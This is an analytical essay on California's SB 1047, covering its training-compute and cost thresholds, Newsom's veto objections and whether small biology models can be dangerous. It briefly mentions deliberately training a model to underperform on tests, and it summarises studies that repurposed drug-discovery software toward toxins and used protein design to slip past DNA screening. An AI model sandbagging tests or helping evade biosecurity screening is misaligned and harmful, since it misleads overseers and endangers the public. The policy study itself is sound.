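# Newsom's objection to the model-size thresholds in SB 1047

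## What did SB 1047 require, and what did Newsom object to?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024, the Senate passed it a day later, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill dealt only with catastrophes, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack doing half a billion dollars of damage to critical infrastructure. Other bills covered deepfakes, election disinformation and health insurers' use of AI. Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in the thirty days up to the veto, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

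People who build and study AI disagreed about SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Elon Musk and several prominent AI researchers supported it, while Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a different law on frontier models, SB 53 (California Governor's Office, 2025). Much of his objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models for regulation by the amount of computation used to train them and the cost of that computation.

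### Training compute

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training consists of adjusting those numbers until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the developer spends on this process. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. (Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second. Here it always means a total.)

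For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training data. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes two operations per parameter. The developer's software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass needs about twice as many operations, which adds another four. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives this derivation and adds that a developer who runs through the data several times must multiply the total for one run by the number of runs.

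Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

SB 1047's main threshold for coverage was 10^26 operations, about 16 times what this model used. Reaching that threshold with the same 15 trillion tokens would have required a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters.

The formula leaves some operations out. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 70B and got 1.2 times the formula's figure. That correction would move the example from a sixteenth of the threshold to about a thirteenth, still far below it. The European Commission uses the same arithmetic. In a worked example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model of 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which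 matches the formula. If the parameter count is secret, an outsider can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Epoch AI puts that share at 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

Training compute depends on how much data a model is trained on as well as its size, so a small model can use more compute than a larger one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes a table of open models in which Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and used about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, while Llama-3.2-3B has nearly twice the parameters but used less than half the compute, because its developer trained it on a quarter as many tokens. In a mixture of experts, a common design, only some of the parameters are used for any given token. Only these active parameters count in the compute formula, so a model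 can take up a great deal of storage and still need only modest training compute.

### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. The developer was to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, which excluded salaries and failed experiments. Together, the two thresholds imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If the market price fell below that, a run of just over 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and would not be covered, so the cost threshold alone would determine which models were covered.

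A model could also become covered through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. That minimum is nearly five times the number of operations in the whole training run in the example above.

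Below that level, the bill had a second category, the "covered model derivative", for copies of a covered model. The original developer's duties also applied to these copies, but some applied only if the developer still controlled the copy. The table shows the full scheme.

| How the model came about | Training or fine-tuning compute | Cost | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | more than 10^26 | more than $100 million | covered model |
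| Fine-tuned from a covered model | at least 3 × 10^25 | more than $10 million | covered model |
| Fine-tuned copy of a covered model | up to 3 × 10^25 | more than $10 million | derivative |
| Copy left unmodified, modified in ways other than fine-tuning, or combined with other software | any | any | derivative |
| Copy of a covered model fine-tuned cheaply | any | $10 million or less | not listed |

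The last row reflects an oddity in the bill's drafting. Read literally, the bill treated a copy that someone had fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars as neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless combining it with other software brought it back under one of those definitions. This gap mattered less in practice because the original developer still had to guard against unsafe modifications of the covered model, including fine-tuning, and test for the risks they posed.

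SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the two compute thresholds by January 2027, and every year after that, so that they covered models posing a significant risk of critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the changes. The dollar amounts were set in the statute and would have changed only with inflation. So even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 operations, the bill would not have covered a model that cost $20 million to train.

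SB 1047 might not have covered any models in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a client alert by the law firm Gibson Dunn, placed the publicly available frontier models "just below" the threshold and predicted that the next generation would cross it. The two accounts differ on how close existing models were to the threshold, but they agree that the bill was aimed at models that developers had yet to release.

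The bill's duties centered on "critical harm," which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere in public, and harm from a larger software product if the covered model had not materially contributed to that harm.

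SB 1047 counted a harm as critical only if a covered model or its derivative had caused or materially enabled it. A smaller model could therefore cause just as many deaths without causing a "critical harm" in the bill's sense. The whistleblower section, however, protected employees who told the authorities that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it expressly included models that were not covered. This provision fits badly with the definition, and it put no safety duty on developers of smaller models, but it suggests that the drafters knew models below the thresholds might be dangerous.

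### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and build in the ability to shut down the model and every derivative under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, follow the protocol, and review it every year. Before releasing the model or using it beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use. From 2026, an outside auditor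 had to check compliance each year, a senior officer had to sign a yearly statement for the state Attorney General, and the developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety at imminent risk, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. Operators of large computing clusters had lighter duties, chiefly to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. As Gibson Dunn pointed out to its clients, a company that only used someone else's covered model in its product had no duties. The bill thus regulated developers, who train models, but not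 deployers, who use them in products or services.

### The veto message, sentence by sentence

In his veto message, Newsom introduced his objection to the thresholds by asking whether regulation should start from the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or whether the state should evaluate the system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 combined the two approaches to some extent. Its thresholds determined which developers had to look for risk, and those developers then had to assess how much risk their models posed before releasing them. A developer whose model proved harmless could release it, but would still be subject to audits and have to file yearly statements. However, the bill had no way to cover an individual model below the thresholds because tests had shown it to be dangerous.

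Newsom wrote that because SB 1047 focused only on the most expensive and largest models, it "could give the public a false sense of security" about control of a fast-moving technology. "Smaller, specialized models," he explained, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted. He presented both points as possibilities and named no such model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which favored the bill, had made a similar point in June. It called it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of critical harm, and concluded that the bill's definition would then need updating.

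The end of that sentence is hard to parse. Newsom added that this would come at the potential expense of innovation that serves the public good. The emergence of dangerous small models wouldn't come at the expense of innovation, so he presumably meant that the bill's false security would. On that reading, he was objecting to the bill's effect on innovation. That objection would count against the bill even if every dangerous model were large, so it is separate from his argument about small models.

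Newsom's next paragraph opens with two sentences about adaptability and a delicate balance. They are too general to test, although the bill's fixed $100 million floor could fairly be called rigid. He then objects that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was deployed in "high-risk environments", was involved in critical decision-making, or used sensitive data. He says the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as "a large system deploys it". This wording is also loose, since systems do not deploy functions. The natural reading is that the bill imposed strict rules on trivial tasks whenever a large model performed them.

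Newsom ended the paragraph by denying that this was the best approach to protecting the public from real threats, but neither paragraph describes a better one. Further down, he asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, which seems to mean a study of where those capabilities are heading. He also pointed to guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was then preparing. This request for better evidence leaves open whether the resulting rules should apply to models, uses or both.

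### Two complaints, two arguments

The paragraphs contain separate arguments with separate premises, and it helps to give them names. Call the one about what the thresholds miss the small-model complaint:

1. SB 1047 puts safety duties only on models above its compute and cost thresholds and on copies made from them.
2. Models below the thresholds, specialized ones included, may become as dangerous as the models above them, or more so.
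3. If the bill becomes law, the public will take it as a sign that dangerous AI is under control.
4. So the bill could leave people feeling safer than they are.

The enrolled text supports premise 1, with the whistleblower clause as a small exception. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the argument depends most heavily on it. Newsom never stated premise 3, but he needs it, because a law does not mislead people merely by covering only part of a danger. For example, special licensing rules for truck drivers have not convinced the public that cars are harmless. Even if all three premises are true, they do not by themselves justify a veto. Newsom must also argue that the harm from a false sense of security would outweigh the benefit of the bill's protection, or that a better bill was achievable.

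The other argument is the deployment complaint. Deployment context means where and for what a system is used, and the argument runs:

1. How dangerous an AI system is depends on its deployment context.
2. Legal duties should be strict where the danger is high and light where it is low.
3. SB 1047's duties depend on a model's training compute and cost and take no account of deployment context.
4. So the bill imposes strict duties on harmless uses of large models, and is not the best way to protect the public.

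Newsom's message states premise 3 and the conclusion but leaves the other premises unstated. Most regulation accepts premise 2. Premise 1 has respectable support. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length, traces AI risks to technical properties combined with social factors, including who operates a system and the setting in which people use it. But this is a weaker claim than Newsom needs. If part of the danger lies in the model itself, the model can be dangerous even when its current use is harmless, and step 4 no longer follows from the premises as stated.

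In legal terms, Newsom's small-model complaint was that SB 1047 was under-inclusive, meaning it missed cases it should cover, and his deployment complaint was that it was also over-inclusive, meaning it covered cases it should leave alone. The deployment complaint became the more prominent one publicly. The California Governor's Office reprinted only that passage in its press release, and Gibson Dunn summarized the governor's case as being that the bill regulated models by cost and size and ignored their function. The Los Angeles Times reported both complaints.

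### What the message leaves undefined

Newsom did not define any of the key terms in his objections. Nobody expects a veto message to include definitions, but whether his claims are true depends on what those terms mean. In several places, a reading that makes a claim easy to defend also makes it uninteresting.

"Smaller" could refer to parameters, training compute or cost, and these measures can disagree. Qwen3-1.7B has fewer parameters than Llama-3.2-3B but used more training compute. Compute and cost are the relevant measures here because Newsom was objecting to thresholds based on them. His objection also depends on how much smaller a model is. A general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is smaller than anything the bill covered, but it could almost certainly be about as dangerous as one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, because nothing abrupt happens at 10^26. Every numerical threshold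 separates some models that are this similar. The claim that a smaller model could be as dangerous becomes interesting and contestable when that model used a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute.

"Specialized" most naturally describes a model built for one domain, such as protein design, but it might also describe a general model fine-tuned for a particular job. The bill did not cover a protein model trained from scratch on a modest budget, but it could cover a specialized version of a covered model, as a new covered model or as a derivative, if the fine-tuning cost enough.

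It is also unclear what Newsom meant by "dangerous". Early in the message he listed misinformation, deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption of the workforce among the risks that other bills addressed. Small models can certainly contribute to these harms. If that is what he meant, premise 2 of the small-model complaint is true but irrelevant, because SB 1047 did not try to prevent them. The complaint counts against this bill only if smaller models threaten harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

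Newsom's complaint about deployment also uses vague terms. "Basic functions" might mean tasks that are simple to perform or tasks where little is at stake. Answering a chemistry question is among the simplest things a language model does, but a few such questions carry high stakes. "High-risk environments" could mean power stations and water plants, or it could mean hospitals, courts and banks. He also used the phrases "critical decision-making" and "sensitive data", which suggest hospitals and banks, where the usual worries are unfair treatment and loss of privacy. Those worries are an odd fit for a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, since a person could use a chatbot to help build a weapon without being in a high-risk environment or having the chatbot make any critical decision.

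Finally, Newsom wrote about models in the small-model passage, as the bill's thresholds did, but about systems in the deployment passage. A model is the trained set of parameters, and a system is what someone builds around it, with an interface, other software, data and a purpose. The EU AI Act makes this distinction explicitly, describing general-purpose models as ones that can go into "a variety of downstream systems or applications" (quoted in the editors' note to Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Training Compute Thresholds*). The California Legislature was less clear, since it defined artificial intelligence as a kind of system, attached its thresholds to models, and never defined "model".

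The switch affects how much premise 3 of the deployment complaint can prove. The same model may be used in a recipe app and a hospital's triage software, so a model has no single deployment context. When the bill's first duties took effect, before training began, it had no deployment context at all. Any rule that starts to apply at training will fail to take account of deployment, whichever models it covers. SB 1047 came closest to regulating systems by counting a covered model's copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, but even then the duties stayed with the developer of the original model.

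## Why did the bill measure compute and cost?

SB 1047's first duties applied before training began, so the bill had to identify the models it covered before anyone could test them for dangerous abilities. A developer planning a large training run already knows roughly how many operations it will take and what they will cost, because it has to book the chips and find the money. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for regulating on that basis in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They discuss American and European rules in general, but most of their reasons also apply to SB 1047.

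### Compute as a first filter

The main argument for measuring compute is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have found relationships, called scaling laws, which show that a model's loss, the size of its errors in predicting the data, falls predictably as developers use more operations to train it. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and their failures matter more because more people use and rely on them.

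Compute is also hard to disguise. A developer could stay under a limit on test scores by training its model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability the test measures, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Outsiders can also check compute, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. SB 1047 relied on this when it required operators of large clusters to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts startups, small businesses and university researchers who cannot afford such large training runs.

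The argument about disguise depends on the words "using the same methods", but Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. They call this natural progress, as opposed to circumvention. That distinction matters for enforcement but much less for safety, because a dangerous model below the threshold is just as dangerous whether its developer circumvented the rule or used better algorithms.

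Heim and Koessler treat compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each were 0.8 and that compute affected risk only through this chain. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The link between capability and risk is probably the weakest, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks. Training compute is an even less reliable guide because models can be improved after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can improve a model as much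 as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

They therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and recommend it only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can start at the threshold, but the developer should be free to drop them if the model proves harmless. Duties should be lighter when they depend on a cruder measure. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, although reaching that number doesn't itself make a platform dangerous.

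Tests of a model's capabilities come closer to measuring risk than compute or cost does, but a developer can't run them until it has a model, and they are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Another alternative is effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. A model trained with efficient new methods might count as having used four times its actual compute, because older methods would have needed that much to match it. This would account for better methods, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, and outsiders might need a company's trade secrets to check the result. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet.

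### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 used the same figure and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". Under the order, companies had to report to the federal government on training runs above the threshold, their security measures for the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things. SB 1047 went further, attaching audits, a shutdown capability and a possible ban on release to the same number. Heim and Koessler hold that stricter duties call for a more exclusive threshold, and SB 1047's was more exclusive than the order's because it added a cost condition.

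Heim and Koessler see a good reason to set a threshold above existing models, because the abilities of models beyond the current frontier are the hardest to predict. They also say that a threshold that high may miss risky models. The EU chose a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which covered several models already in use. So SB 1047's drafters accepted some risk of missing dangerous models in return for a law that affected very few companies.

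The executive order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this threshold for two reasons. Researchers had not established scaling laws for specialized biology tools, and those tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many developers. That is a reasonable case against including one, but without it the bill had no provision aimed at specialized models, which Newsom later singled out.

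The $100 million figure began as an estimate of what 10^26 operations would cost. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note from the day after the bill was introduced, put the cost of training a system with that much compute at over $100 million. In July another law firm, Foley & Lardner (2024), still treated the two figures as roughly the same threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at $70 million.

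Their $70 million estimate assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic. At that rate, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to perform about 7 × 10^14 operations per second to finish a run of 10^26 operations. That is around 70 percent of the H100's rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision, well above the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI gives for large runs. At 40 percent, the same run would cost about $125 million. So in 2024, a developer using exactly 10^26 operations could have been above or below the cost threshold, depending on the price it assumed and how efficiently it used its chips.

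### The clause on similar performance

Early drafts had no cost condition, and they could cover a model that didn't reach 10^26 operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a bill that also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly to one that reached that threshold on common benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI models. The Senate passed a version with a similar clause by 32 votes to 1.

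The clause appears as deleted text in the California Legislature's 5 June version of the bill. It applied to a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat, on benchmarks of general performance, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". This was close to a threshold for effective compute. It fixed a level of ability, the one that 10^26 operations could produce with 2024 methods, and let the number of operations fall as methods improved. If better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach that level, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered.

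On 5 June Wiener removed this clause and added the $100 million condition. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* (2024), critics had worried that the clause would cover smaller models over time and that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations. Wiener wanted to leave startups "free to innovate without any new burdens". He had announced the cost condition in advance, telling an audience that the bill was not meant to cover startups or "folks who are creating smaller models", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

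The change was larger than it might look. Previously a model was covered if it met either of two conditions, but now it had to meet two at once, one of them new. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024). He did think that after the change nobody could plausibly claim the bill would burden academics or small businesses.

The deleted clause would have answered much of Newsom's complaint about small models. The version of the bill that passed the Senate would have covered cheaper general models as soon as they matched what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Wiener dropped the clause after critics said it covered models that were too small, and Newsom then objected that the bill left smaller models out. Newsom was right to judge the text the Legislature sent him, but the gap he found came from an amendment, and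 a law based on compute need not have it.

Keeping the clause would not have fully answered Newsom's objection. A model built to design proteins would do badly on benchmarks of general performance, so the clause would have missed specialized models, even dangerous ones. It would also have been hard to apply, because the bill's duties began before training. A developer would have had to predict its model's scores, and Heim and Koessler describe such forecasts as highly unreliable. A company spending $20 million on a training run could not have been sure whether the law applied to it, and such certainty is one of the main advantages of measuring compute.

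### The limited duty exemption

Early drafts also had a provision for large models that were harmless. In the March version, developers could make a "positive safety determination" for a covered model if they could reasonably rule out that it had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability meant the ability to enable one of the catastrophes listed in the bill. By June the provision was called the "limited duty exemption" and had a softer standard. The developer now had to give "reasonable assurance", which under the bill did not mean certainty. An exemption freed the developer from most of the bill's duties.

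A developer could claim the exemption before training if the planned model would be no more capable than an existing one that either clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or was itself exempt. Otherwise it could test the finished model and claim the exemption then. In either case it had to certify its grounds under penalty of perjury. The June amendments created a small problem for developers claiming the exemption before training. Wiener deleted every mention of benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, but developers still had to compare models on the benchmarks relevant to that definition.

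The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection abolished the exemption in its amendments for the hearing of 18 June, for two reasons. One came from an opponent of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that developers could not know whether a model was safe until they had trained it, and could not train it until they knew. The committee agreed that it was confusing to ask developers to certify a model that did not exist. But the June text did not really create a catch-22, because claiming the exemption was optional. A developer without one could train its model under the bill's safeguards, then claim the exemption later based on its test results.

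The committee's other reason was that SB 1047 rested on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This reasoning uses compute as a measure of risk, which Heim and Koessler advise against. It is also hard to reconcile with the committee's statement, in the same analysis, that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". The committee's remedy was to let a regulator raise the threshold. But raising it removes duties from every model of a given size, so raising it to help a harmless model is safe only if other models of that size are harmless too.

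Heim and Koessler approved of a provision in the EU AI Act that lets a developer show that its model poses no systemic risk even though it crossed the compute threshold. They thought companies under Biden's order should be able to relax their security measures on similar grounds. The final version of SB 1047 did not let developers avoid its audits and yearly statements by making a similar case.

The clearest example of what Newsom objected to in his deployment complaint is a harmless large model with strict duties, and the exemption would have dealt with that case. Mowshowitz thought it did an "excellent job" of protecting against false positives, meaning harmless models that the threshold caught by mistake. But it would not have satisfied Newsom entirely, because it depended on what a model could do, regardless of where it was used. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon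 would have kept all its duties even if its developer offered it only inside a recipe app.

### Resetting the thresholds

Instead of the exemption, the committee relied on the regulator's power to change the compute thresholds starting in 2027. The regulator could lower the main threshold if smaller models became dangerous. It could also raise the threshold if models trained with 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 operations became common, to avoid having to process too much paperwork about smaller ones.

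The committee was more worried about the threshold for fine-tuning. The original developer remained responsible for versions of its model that others fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the main threshold. But fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with very little data. The committee compared a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 with the company's statement that fine-tuning begins to have an effect with 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The leaked figure is 65 million times that amount. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee its model's safety under such a wide range of modifications, and expected later evidence to show where the threshold should be.

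The committee gave this power to a new Frontier Model Division. Wiener dropped the division in August, the Los Angeles Times reported, and the enrolled bill gave the power to the Government Operations Agency. The bill would have required the agency to consider similar federal thresholds, the views of industry, academics and others, and the amount of compute used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. The last item excluded models below the threshold, though a dangerous one would be the best evidence for lowering it. The agency could still have considered such a model under its general instruction to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. If it issued no new figures, the original ones would have stayed in force.

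The $100 million floor stayed outside the agency's power, so the amount of compute that really determined coverage was

effective threshold = the larger of (compute threshold) and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at first, so that any training run above one threshold is also above the other. If the price of compute then halves, the same run costs $50 million and is no longer covered. A developer now has to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, so the effective compute threshold has doubled without any decision by the agency or the Legislature.

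Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, an effective threshold that started at 10^26 operations would reach 4 × 10^26 after about four years and 10^27 after about seven, and the inflation adjustment would raise it slightly more. If 10^26 operations cost only $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the effective threshold would have started at about 1.4 × 10^26.

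The cost floor also made it easier for the agency to narrow the bill than to widen it. Raising the compute threshold far enough would always narrow the bill, but lowering it would have no effect once the cost condition was the stricter of the two. So the agency could have eased the burden on large models by updating the threshold, but it could have done very little about the danger Newsom described from smaller ones.

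The most expensive models would still have been covered. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold each year. If the largest runs kept growing at that pace, they would be about 18 times bigger after 2.1 years, while the effective threshold would only double. This partly reassured Mowshowitz, who expected that anyone training on $100 million of compute in 2026 would be following developers who had already trained something bigger. The models that were no longer covered would be behind the frontier, and how much that matters depends on how dangerous those models can be.

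Falling prices do not make a given model safer. Heim and Koessler point out that they let more developers cross a compute threshold without changing what a given amount of compute can produce. A regulator might still raise the threshold to spare smaller companies, but that would mean accepting more risk. SB 1047's cost floor would have had the same effect automatically as prices fell. The committee wrote in its analysis that the Legislature might have to change the floor if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of critical harm. When it considered a later bill on frontier models in 2025, the committee protected startups by adding to the compute threshold a test of the developer's annual revenue, which does not loosen as chips get cheaper.

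## Can a small specialized model be as dangerous as a large general one?

Biology and chemistry are the best fields for testing Newsom's point about "specialized" models. Researchers in both fields build AI models for a single job, such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing molecules for a new drug, and SB 1047 counted mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons among its critical harms. The known models of this kind fall far below the bill's thresholds. That gap matters if they can help someone make such a weapon as much as the large general models the bill targeted.

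### How much compute biological models use

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Training compute is known for only a small subset of these models, and ranges from 10^17 operations, roughly a day's work for one chip, to 10^24, a hundredth of SB 1047's compute threshold. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10^24-operation run in the high millions of dollars, also well below the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

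Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, is among the largest. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, according to Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*. If each base pair counts as one token, the usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

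or about one forty-sixth of the threshold. Narrower models need even less. The top protein language models, which learn general patterns from protein sequences, use about ten times the training compute of models such as AlphaFold that predict one property, Epoch AI found.

Training compute for biological sequence models has grown more slowly than once seemed likely. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, reported that it was rising eight- to tenfold a year. The largest model at the time was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model that used about 6 × 10^23 operations in 2023. At ninefold growth a year, a successor would have passed 10^26 in a little over two years, but the largest runs in the newer database are still around 10^24.

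Epoch AI thinks progress in biology depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities someone could misuse. This is a bigger problem for SB 1047 than the low compute totals, because a regulator can lower a threshold, but a threshold is only useful if models with more compute tend to be more dangerous. That relationship looks weak in biology.

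Specialized models can also be large. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) calls it the company's first domain-specific frontier model. SB 1047 could have covered such a model if its developer had fine-tuned it from a covered one, so Newsom's objection concerns specialized models that a university group can train from scratch.

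### The toxic-molecule study

The best-known demonstration that a small specialized model can be turned to harm came more than two years before the veto. The organizers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug developer, to speak about misuse of AI in drug discovery. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues set the company's software to favor toxic molecules, which it normally penalized. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts that within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules it rated highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even deadlier. The researchers wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

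The 40,000 molecules are predictions, and nobody made any of them. A prediction of toxicity does not show whether a chemist could make the substance, whether it would be stable, or whether anyone could deliver it to many people. Urbina's team worried that someone could get such a molecule made, because many companies make chemicals to order and few checks stop them from making a new poison.

In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) replied that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This objection has force because a group that wants a nerve agent can choose one that chemists have known for decades, and usually lacks the means to produce and use it. The software's rediscovery of a known agent is good evidence that its predictions are sensible, but it gives an attacker nothing they could not already find out. New molecules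 would help an attacker more where controls rely on lists of known ones.

The study still attracted official attention, and Urbina and his colleagues briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They recommended several measures that don't depend on a model's size, including giving outsiders access to models through a controlled interface, setting up a hotline for reporting misuse, and teaching ethics to computing students.

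### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Biologists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, which can check the order against known dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis as a key choke point because it turns a computer design into physical instructions for making a protein.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, describes a test of nucleic acid screening software by researchers led by Microsoft. They used freely available protein design models to generate thousands of altered versions of a toxin, and the software failed to flag thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the software's suppliers on an update, after which the tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous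 sequences, reported Donlon, a trade journalist.

The experiment took place entirely in simulation. The redesigned proteins kept the toxin's predicted structure and, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, "potentially its function", so some or most of them might have been harmless. The 3 percent that the updated software missed are therefore not a count of working toxins. But the study does show that small, openly available models, trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, could weaken a defense that biosecurity policy relies on. This is the evidence from biology that comes closest to what Newsom described.

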